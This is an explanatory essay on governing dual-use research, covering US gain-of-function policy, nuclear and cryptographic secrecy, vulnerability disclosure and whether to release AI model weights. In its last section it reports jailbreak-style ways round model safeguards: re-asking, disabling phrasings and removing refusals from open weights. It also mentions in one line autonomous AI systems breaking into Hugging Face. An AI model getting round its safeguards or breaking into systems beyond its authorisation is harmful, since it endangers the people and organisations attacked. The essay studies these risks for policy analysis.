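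President Trump's executive order of May 2025 suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful. The order also told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, but they took more than a year. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

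The United States Government (2026) issued a new policy in July that abandons the list of germs. It bars federal funding for any research that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of seven outcomes, such as helping a germ to spread or resist treatment, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that "could potentially" produce such an outcome may go ahead if an independent body finds that the ban does not cover it. Applicants must state in writing whether a project falls into either class. A researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose existing grants and be denied new ones for up to five years.

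Whether a project is banned or only reviewed therefore depends on whether its risk is substantial or potential, but the policy gives no figures or worked examples to distinguish the two. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits, although the policy elsewhere describes the banned research as work whose benefits do not outweigh its risks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter rules, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to a source cited by 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. A strategist at the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning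 the work.

Federal agencies had until 17 November 2026 to publish guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists.

### What oversight caught and missed

Reviewers have examined very little research. The advisory board considered six manuscripts between 2004 and 2017, according to the National Academies. *Nature* sought a technical assessment of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk. By the usual count, only three projects went through the health department's special review in the five years after the 2017 framework began.

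These low numbers could mean that dangerous experiments are rare or that the system missed them. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, told the National Academies that a scientist could have a very successful career without ever thinking about the issue, and that few of his colleagues knew of the advisory board. Since researchers usually decided whether to flag their own projects, nobody knows how many they should have flagged. The 2026 policy could help answer this, because the new review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which applicants report no danger.

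The 15 agents listed in the policies of 2012 and 2014 did not include mousepox, the virus involved in the accident that gave "dual-use" its newer meaning. The policies also did not cover computer modelling of how a poison might spread through the milk supply, which had caused an earlier dispute over publication. Presenters at the National Academies meetings called the policy too narrow, but also too broad, because plenty of harmless work involved the listed agents.

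Other work escaped oversight because of who paid for it. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox. A drug company had funded the work, so the American policies did not apply. The 2026 policy covers somewhat more privately funded work, because a university that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its research in the field and report dangerous projects that other funders support. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law.

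Ordinary laws can cover private laboratories, and companies do not always resist them. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how towns around Boston passed their own rules on recombinant DNA, and how such rules spread even as fears about the work receded. Academic scientists resented the rules, but biotechnology firms and their investors welcomed them because clear local rules made business more predictable.

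### If all research is dual-use

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments handle security risks in science, objects to singling out a few dangerous projects. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that any research can be dual-use and that new threats are most likely to arise where nobody is looking for them. His example is a drug company whose researchers built AI models to predict whether molecules were toxic. After being invited to a security conference, they found that their system could propose 40,000 probable poisons in under six hours. They had worked on dangerous substances before but had never considered the possibility of misuse.

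Evans accepts that lists have a limited but essential use. He objects that the government spends most of its effort on research it already knows to be worrying. He would teach students to think about security from the start, add social scientists and security experts to the panels that award grants, and have funders try different methods and publish the results.

Defenders of the concept can grant his premise. *Biotechnology, Security and the Search for Limits* records Fink himself saying that hostile people could misuse almost all biotechnology that serves human health. His committee still drew up a list. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) argues that the idea of dual use helps people match the strength of oversight to the size of the risk, though it does not settle what to forbid. Pannu and colleagues also want reviewers to focus on the gravest harms, above all pandemics,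 because reviewers cannot examine every possible accident or crime.

Evans is right that a list does little to reveal unfamiliar dangers, and the drug company's discovery supports his view. But his proposals would work mainly through education and discussion. To refuse a grant or punish a false statement, an agency needs a boundary that researchers can recognise beforehand. The 2026 policy drops the list of germs, partly in line with his advice, but attaches heavy penalties to a vaguer definition. That may discourage harmless work without making anyone more curious about new risks.

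### Applying the scheme to AI

A proposal from 2024 would treat research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern. It adapts the seven categories of dangerous experiment to AI and recommends tests for deliberate abuse, checks on training data and hidden watermarks in machine-written text. It would also divide responsibility among developers, the companies that build on their models, and users.

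These measures are reasonable, but most do not depend on the biological scheme. American policy separated a small number of worrying experiments from the rest of biology, whereas this proposal classifies a whole field as worrying. The proposal also concedes that the usual penalty, loss of public funding, has little effect on AI companies that rely on private investors.

Pannu and colleagues propose a closer match for AI models trained on biological data, such as genetic sequences. They take the experimental outcomes that American policy treats as dangerous and ask whether a model could help someone achieve each one. Evaluators would test for these abilities before release instead of relying on a list of germs, starting with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic. Developers would decide in advance which safeguards each result requires. Testing can be risky, because the surest way to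 check a design that a model produces is to make it in a laboratory. The researchers therefore recommend harmless substitutes that still let evaluators measure the ability.

Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, would start earlier, with a review before training. Either of two facts would trigger it:

1. The developer can reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous ability.
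2. The training data includes sensitive information about germs.

Reviewers would then compare the risks with the benefits and could recommend leaving out some data, restricting access or, as a last resort, not building the model. Hanke and colleagues argue that such a review is feasible because developers often build a biological model for a stated purpose, much as a scientist designs an experiment. Most of these developers are academics, so funders could require the review. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5 percent had any safeguards against misuse.

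Like the older policies, the proposal gives academic developers who expect delay or a lost grant a reason not to report risky projects. The second trigger helps because it is easier to check what data a developer plans to use than to predict what a model will learn. Federal policy has moved the other way. The 2024 policy recommended voluntary reviews of some computational work, but its replacement mostly exempts research done purely on computers and asks a group of officials to monitor AI in biology. The funding ban still applies to proposals to make a dangerous agent that a computer has designed.

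### One training run, many abilities

A biologist who applies for a grant states the purpose of the experiment, and a reviewer can reject it without stopping the laboratory's other work. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparably specific purpose to state. A single training run can improve the model at poetry, tax law and virology together, and it also produces some abilities that nobody intended. Hanke and colleagues draw this contrast and recommend early review for specialised biological models, while developers of general-purpose AI rely mainly on later tests and safeguards.

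A list of dangerous abilities can guide those tests, but it serves a different purpose from Fink's list of dangerous experiments, which was meant to stop people from creating something harmful. Testing a model after training reveals abilities that already exist. The developer is then in a position closer to that of the advisory board in 2011, although it can still keep an unreleased model on its own servers.

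Some decisions around a training run resemble experiments, in that each has a purpose and somebody could review it beforehand. For example, a developer chooses whether to include data about dangerous viruses, to train a finished model further on laboratory work, or to connect it to automated laboratory equipment. The makers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left some data on viruses out of its training. According to Hanke and colleagues, the model became worse at tasks open to misuse but kept its general performance. However, reviewing such decisions would not catch abilities that emerge from ordinary text, and banning all scientific text would make a general-purpose model much less useful.

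Leaving data out of a model's training is like using the weakened bacteria of Asilomar, since both build a limit into the model or organism. But the bacteria only had to protect careful scientists from their own mistakes. Anyone who holds a model's weights can try to restore a missing ability by training the model on the omitted data. Hanke and colleagues report that this can work, so a safeguard that is adequate against accidents may fail against a determined user.

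Asilomar's scale of containment is easier to adapt to AI than the list of experiments. Pannu and colleagues cite OpenAI's safety framework, which at the time sorted models into four levels of risk, from low to critical. A developer can use such levels to decide how strongly to guard a model and who may use it, and can revise them as evidence accumulates, as NIH revised its rules. But a model's level depends on its test results, whereas the levels at Asilomar depended on the type of experiment, which everyone knew in advance. A test that misses an ability therefore leads the developer to choose precautions that are too weak.

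## Secrecy and disclosure in nuclear physics, cryptography and computer security

A rule restricting information works only while the information stays secret. Long before the dispute over the bird flu papers, nuclear physicists, cryptographers and computer security researchers had argued about what to publish. Some of their secrets lasted for decades and others for weeks, and secrecy itself sometimes did harm.

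### Szilard and the fission papers

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could multiply and produce enormous energy. He patented this chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on AI safety. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and it is unclear which of the two Szilard intended.

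Szilard knew of no element that would react in this way until chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. In March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found that uranium releases about two neutrons for each one it absorbs, and Enrico Fermi's group got the same result in the same building at Columbia University. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, from an official American history, records that Szilard and Edward Teller opposed publication while Fermi favoured it. Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work and thought it cautious to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it cautious to assume that it would work and take precautions.

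Fermi gave way, but keeping the secret also depended on Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was doing similar experiments. In February, Szilard had asked him to discuss any such results only privately with physicists in Britain, France and the United States. In March, Joliot-Curie's group announced that splitting uranium releases neutrons. He rejected a further appeal as too late, because American newspapers had already reported related work. In April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons are released. Within days, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible new explosive. Grace concludes that the French publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

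Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American physicists set up a committee to hold back papers on fission. Szilard also persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it useful in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that contained impurities and got a discouraging result, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. The Germans might have discovered the mistake if Fermi had published his measurement. But some of them suspected the impurities anyway, and the army thought pure graphite too expensive. Grace judges that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

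The lack of publications also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

### Spies and allies

The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, kept its work secret from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence before its first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union took until August 1949 to explode a close copy because it first had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Historians usually estimate that spying saved it only a year or two.

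Hatz compares three views of this history. Grace judges that Szilard had limited or ambiguous success, but credits him with encouraging later censorship and making physicists think about how others might use their work. Toby Ord, who is more sceptical, argues that since even Los Alamos leaked, an AI project with the same security would leak its key ideas too, and rival teams would stay close behind. He therefore rejects plans to postpone work on AI safety until just before powerful systems arrive, because the leading team would have little time left to do it. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can do harm even when nothing leaks, because it weakens discussion inside an organisation and destroys the trust that rivals need to cooperate. They say excessive secrecy was one reason support for the Baruch Plan faded.

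These judgments are compatible because they concern different aims. Szilard wanted to delay an enemy, and even a year's delay would have been valuable in wartime. Ord asks whether a leader can count on a long head start, which is a much harder test for secrecy to meet. His inference also depends on how much a rival needs besides ideas, since the Soviet Union had the bomb design long before it had the plutonium.

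Secrecy also lost the United States some of its allies' goodwill. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, but a 1946 American law cut Britain off from further information. Britain built its own bomb at great expense and tested it in 1952.

### Born secret

The Atomic Energy Act created a category called restricted data, which covers all information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of their explosive material, unless the government releases it. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists. The rule can therefore apply to something a private citizen works out without ever seeing a government document.

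The government tested the rule in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and factory tours. In March, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing the article. Warren doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner, and he considered the risk of nuclear war worse than wrongly restricting the press.

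The design stayed secret for six more months. The lawsuit prompted other people to look for it, and one of them found a sensitive government report on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeal court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

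There is no public evidence that any country used Morland's article to build a hydrogen bomb, which suggests that publishing it did little damage. This is weak evidence about other secrets, because very few countries that lacked a hydrogen bomb in 1979 could have used the article. They would first have needed an ordinary nuclear bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb.

The United States has not extended the born-secret rule to science in general. The National Academies describe a Reagan administration directive that made open release the norm for research unless the government had classified it.

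### What cryptographers keep secret

Cryptographers design ciphers, which scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist teaching in Paris, argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures everything except the key. He reasoned that many soldiers handle the equipment, so the enemy will eventually capture some of it, and that an army can change a key overnight but needs much longer to replace all its machines.

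Modern cryptographers added a second reason, that publishing a design lets people test it by trying to break it. Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should not rely on the secrecy of a method. It does not address whether someone who finds a weakness in a cipher that millions of people already use should publish the attack, although people sometimes use it to argue for publishing everything.

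Intelligence agencies have kept some discoveries secret for years. In 1973, Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, devised a form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Researchers at MIT published the same method, now called RSA, in 1977, ending a British lead of about four years. GCHQ did not disclose Cocks's work until 1997.

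Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974 and built a defence into DES, the American standard cipher of the time. They kept quiet at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. Until then, the secrecy protected users of DES, but designers of other ciphers did not know what to guard against, and FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, turned out to be easy to break.

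### Review before publication, and export controls

University researchers began publishing important work on encryption in the 1970s, which alarmed the NSA. In 1977 one of its employees warned a professional society that its conference might break arms export rules. The next year the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after he protested. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a way to review papers before publication.

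In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA but could ignore its advice. Davida, who was a member, dissented. Some authors took part, but the arrangement fell out of use as the field grew. It also could not keep a paper secret once several people had copies. In 1989, for example, Xerox agreed at the NSA's request not to publish an encryption method by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but a copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

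Export controls had more force because breaking them was a crime. American law treated encryption software as a munition, and for years companies could easily export it only if they limited its strength, typically to 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days by trying them on idle computers. People abroad could also get strong encryption. For example, the rules exempted printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code on paper and volunteers scanned it in.

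The export limit on encryption strength did harm long after the government relaxed it in 2000. Software makers had built weak export-grade encryption into their products and left it there. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force many websites and browsers to use it.

The same controls also restricted what researchers could publish. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, and the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999 by two votes to one. The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case is therefore a weaker precedent for a right to publish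 code than people often assume.

### AI finds new weaknesses

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or a piece of software. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes an advance against a simplified version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, and explains that neither result affects working systems.

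Publishing the HAWK attack was an easy choice because nobody had deployed HAWK. Criminals had nothing to break, and everyone else avoided adopting a weak standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at code-breaking, since cryptographers were already replacing the older methods. Publication also let outsiders check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an attack faster. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

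Other discoveries affect cryptography in use today. On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of weaknesses in it, which the agencies did not consider an immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The NSA urged the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A presidential order from June had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest.

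Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement three days later. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them to the government. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

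Accounts conflict on how far the government went. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a *New York Times* story based on unnamed sources. In that account, the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports a request to pause, but could not establish whether every company complied. By 8 December the NSA was disputing such reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The companies' joint statement does not mention a request.

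Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that ciphers earn trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

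The joint statement gives her argument some support, because if two companies found weaknesses independently within months, a third could do the same, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. A pause would also stop warnings like the one of 2 December, which came from this research. The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and a pause would leave fewer results to steal. But tighter security and a small team would reduce that risk without stopping the warnings.

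The case for withholding the methods is stronger. Organisations can begin to replace their cryptography once they know that it is weak, without knowing how the attack works. But if federal agencies need until 2035 to do this, the methods may have to stay secret for nine years. GCHQ's lead in public-key encryption lasted four years, when few people worked on the subject and none of them had AI. New cryptography also cannot protect messages that have already been intercepted, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

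Secrecy also prevents outsiders in this case from judging how serious the weaknesses are or whether the government has responded well. VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models without announcing it. He considers this hidden oversight smart, but Zaidi and Dafoe's point about deliberation applies directly to it.

### How security researchers disclose flaws

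Computer security researchers find mistakes in software that let an outsider do something the program should prevent. In the 1990s many of them published such flaws at once because makers ignored private warnings. Most now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure:

1. The researcher tells the software's maker privately.
2. The maker gets a fixed time to write a correction, called a patch. Google's Project Zero, a well-known team of researchers, allows 90 days.
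3. The maker releases the patch, and the researcher publishes the flaw.
4. If the maker misses the deadline, the researcher usually publishes anyway.

The threat of publication makes companies act. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) found that disclosure made software vendors about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Other things may have improved over those years too, so the deadline probably explains only part of the drop.

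Publication also helps attackers. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș (2012) used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These early attacks lasted ten months on average and mostly hit few targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Even a patch reveals information, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed.

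Whether it is safer to keep a software flaw secret than to disclose it depends partly on how often somebody else finds the same flaw. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied a private collection of secret flaws in 2017 and estimated that outsiders discovered about 6 percent of them each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15 to 20 percent a year for flaws in widely used software. The two studies looked at different kinds of flaws, and both predate capable AI. If many people now run similar models on the same code, they will probably find the same flaws more often.

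The NSA's experience shows the risk of keeping a software flaw secret. For years the agency used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers without telling Microsoft. It appears to have warned the company only after somebody stole its hacking tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools in April. In May criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up files on more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Many computer owners had still not installed the patch.

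AI has made software flaws much quicker to find, but not equally quick to fix. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. In late 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4 percent of the total were marked as fixed. Some reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it. Still, a 90-day deadline works only if somebody has time to write the patch, and a volunteer who receives dozens of reports at once may not.

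### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare these fields by asking whether a piece of published knowledge helps people who want to cause harm more than it helps people who want to prevent it. The factors it considers reduce to four main questions.

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what attackers would know anyway, because publication adds little if attackers can discover the knowledge themselves or get it from each other. They do not accept the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, and they advise researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. Joliot-Curie's reply to Szilard shows the problem with this excuse, since every group can use it and then nobody holds anything back. What defenders already know matters too, because they gain nothing from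 a warning about a danger they already understand.

It also matters who can use the knowledge. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, skill or rare materials. Publication most helps people who could apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Attack code for a software flaw helps thousands of unskilled people, whereas Morland's article could have helped only a handful of governments.

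Publication helps defenders only if a fix is possible. Knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better bunker, so publishing the method in the 1960s would have helped countries attack each other and done almost nothing for their defence. Publishing research on a disease is more likely to help defenders if researchers can develop a vaccine in reasonable time.

Finally, the fix has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the site once. In 2003 a computer security researcher, following the customs of his field, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and its lock. Fixes usually spread fast in computer security, but the only complete remedy for this flaw was to replace the locks, building by building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

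| Knowledge | Would attackers have it anyway? | Who could use it? | Is there a fix? | How fast does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in popular software | Often | Almost anyone, once attack code exists | Usually | Hours to months |
| The master-key method | Some probably would | Anyone with an ordinary key and some skill | Only new locks | Over years, if at all |
| Uranium enrichment in the 1960s | A few states | States with enough industry | No | Not applicable |
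| The cipher weaknesses of 2026 | Unclear, but two companies found some separately | Probably only those with great computing power | Yes, post-quantum methods | Over years |

### How the speed of fixing changes the answer

An invented example shows how these factors interact. A researcher finds a flaw in a program that runs on a million computers. The maker needs 60 days to write a patch, and the harm ends in a year, when the owners retire the program. While the flaw is secret, a few attackers who have found it themselves break into 200 computers a day. Once it is public, attackers break into 2,000 a day until owners start installing the patch, and the number then falls in proportion to the share of computers patched.

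If the researcher tells nobody, attackers make 200 × 365 = 73,000 break-ins. If the researcher tells the maker and publishes when the patch is ready, attackers make 200 × 60 = 12,000 break-ins before the patch is released. Owners then install it at a steady pace, so until the last owner has finished, an average of half the computers are exposed and attackers make an average of 1,000 break-ins a day.

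| Choice | Owners take 30 days to install the patch | Owners take 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 73,000 break-ins | 73,000 |
| Publish at once | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| Tell the maker, then publish with the patch | 42,000 | 192,000 |

Coordinated disclosure causes the fewest break-ins when owners install the patch quickly. When they install it slowly, it causes more than twice as many break-ins as silence, even though the flaw, the patch and the attackers are the same. Silence becomes the better choice when installation takes 61 days. Publishing at once is worse than silence in both cases, because attackers have 60 days to exploit the flaw before a patch exists.

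Coordinated disclosure can become the better choice again if attackers get better at finding the flaw themselves. If AI raised the number of break-ins during secrecy from 200 a day to 800, silence would lead to 292,000 break-ins over the year, compared with 228,000 under coordinated disclosure with slow owners. AI may therefore strengthen the case for disclosure, but it may also make disclosure more dangerous by flooding maintainers with reports.

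Shevlane and Dafoe apply their framework to AI and tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant share of cases, more often than publishing computer security research does. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary human habits rather than code. In one case, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but using it would require someone to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real callers.

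Their conclusion covers only security, not the other benefits of open science. It also fits some kinds of AI knowledge better than others. A method for finding software flaws can help defenders a great deal if maintainers can keep up with the reports, but a better method for imitating voices does little to help people who receive calls that use it.

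## Releasing or withholding AI models

Unlike a published method of attack, which somebody still has to carry out, a published model can do much of the work itself. Developers also have more choices than researchers publishing a paper, because they can let people use a model without giving them a copy.

### Four kinds of openness

People who call an AI company open may mean that it publishes its methods, releases its models' weights, lets the public use its models through a service, or reports safety information such as test results and accidents.

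A company can offer access to a model, publish its weights, disclose how it was trained, or report safety tests without doing the others. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it sold access to the public and reported tests of dangerous behaviour. It withheld the weights, and it also kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 but no safety framework, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

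Each kind of disclosure benefits different people. Published methods mostly help rival developers who can afford to train a model, while published weights help anyone with the hardware to run them. Offering the model as a service helps customers and lets the developer monitor how they use it. Safety information helps people decide whether to trust the company or regulate it. It is therefore consistent to want a company to report every accident but never publish its models' weights.

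### From secrecy to full release

| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Anything, including deleting the model | Research models that OpenAI has not released |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the developer chooses | Monitor them and end their access | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
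| Public service | Any customer | Monitor, refuse requests, ban users, withdraw the model | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Set licence terms and give advice | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| Weights, training data and code | Anyone, including people who want to repeat the training | The same | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the distinction between offering a model as a service and releasing its weights as the important one, because only releasing the weights is irreversible. A carmaker that recalls a car can write to the owners, but nobody keeps a register of who has copied a model's weights. The developer also cannot shut down what others have built with them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025)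 points out that the same is true after a leak, even if the company never meant to publish the weights.

The profile advises developers to offer a model as a service first and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a long enough period. This is sensible, but a trial on the developer's own servers tests the model with its safeguards on, and people who download the weights can remove the safeguards.

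### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights stress scrutiny, competition, defence and the spread of power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accepts several of these benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires the weights. Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack with a leading closed model, and estimated that it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models.

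The argument about defence comes from Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights. When OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Delangue says the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Jeremy Howard made the argument about power in a 2023 essay. He warned that if only a few companies and governments are allowed to have the strongest models, they will gain power over everyone else.

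Opponents of open release reply that the safeguards can be removed. The safety organisation SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking and biology tasks that could serve harmful ends. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of them, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated and says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

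Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Far.ai, another safety group, found hundreds of phrasings that disable safeguards across the board in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the developers can at least fix these flaws. A closed model's refusals also block defenders whom the developer cannot recognise, a drawback that opponents of open release tend to leave out.

The two sides are partly talking about different users. Hugging Face has skilled staff who can start using a model within hours. Papadatos is thinking of hospitals, and a free model is little help to a hospital that has nobody to run it.

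### Marginal risk

Most people in this dispute accept that the right question is how much harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. This addition is the marginal risk. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for open-weight models:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the harm that already occurs without open-weight models.
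3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Find evidence of how much the release would add.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

If a model can explain how to grow a dangerous germ but a library book explains it equally well, the marginal risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps needed to assess this risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

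How much risk a model's release adds depends heavily on the baseline. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of a human expert. That sounds alarming compared with having no AI at all, but the release added little because the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well and were already public.

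This reasoning has a weakness when developers apply it one after another. Suppose the best open-weight model helps a novice complete 40 percent of some dangerous task, and everyone agrees not to publish a model that adds more than five percentage points. Ten developers then publish models in turn, each adding three points. All ten models pass, and novices can now complete 70 percent of the task. A developer can avoid this by also measuring against a fixed baseline, such as what novices manage without any AI, although that comparison doesn't measure what its own release would change.

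The capabilities of closed models are also a doubtful baseline for judging open-weight releases. The fair comparison is with what attackers can get a closed model to do. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, but a release that only equals them can still add a lot of risk. Opus 4.7 could probably do much of what SaferAI asked, but it refused. An equally capable model whose refusals anyone can remove makes those abilities available for the first time.

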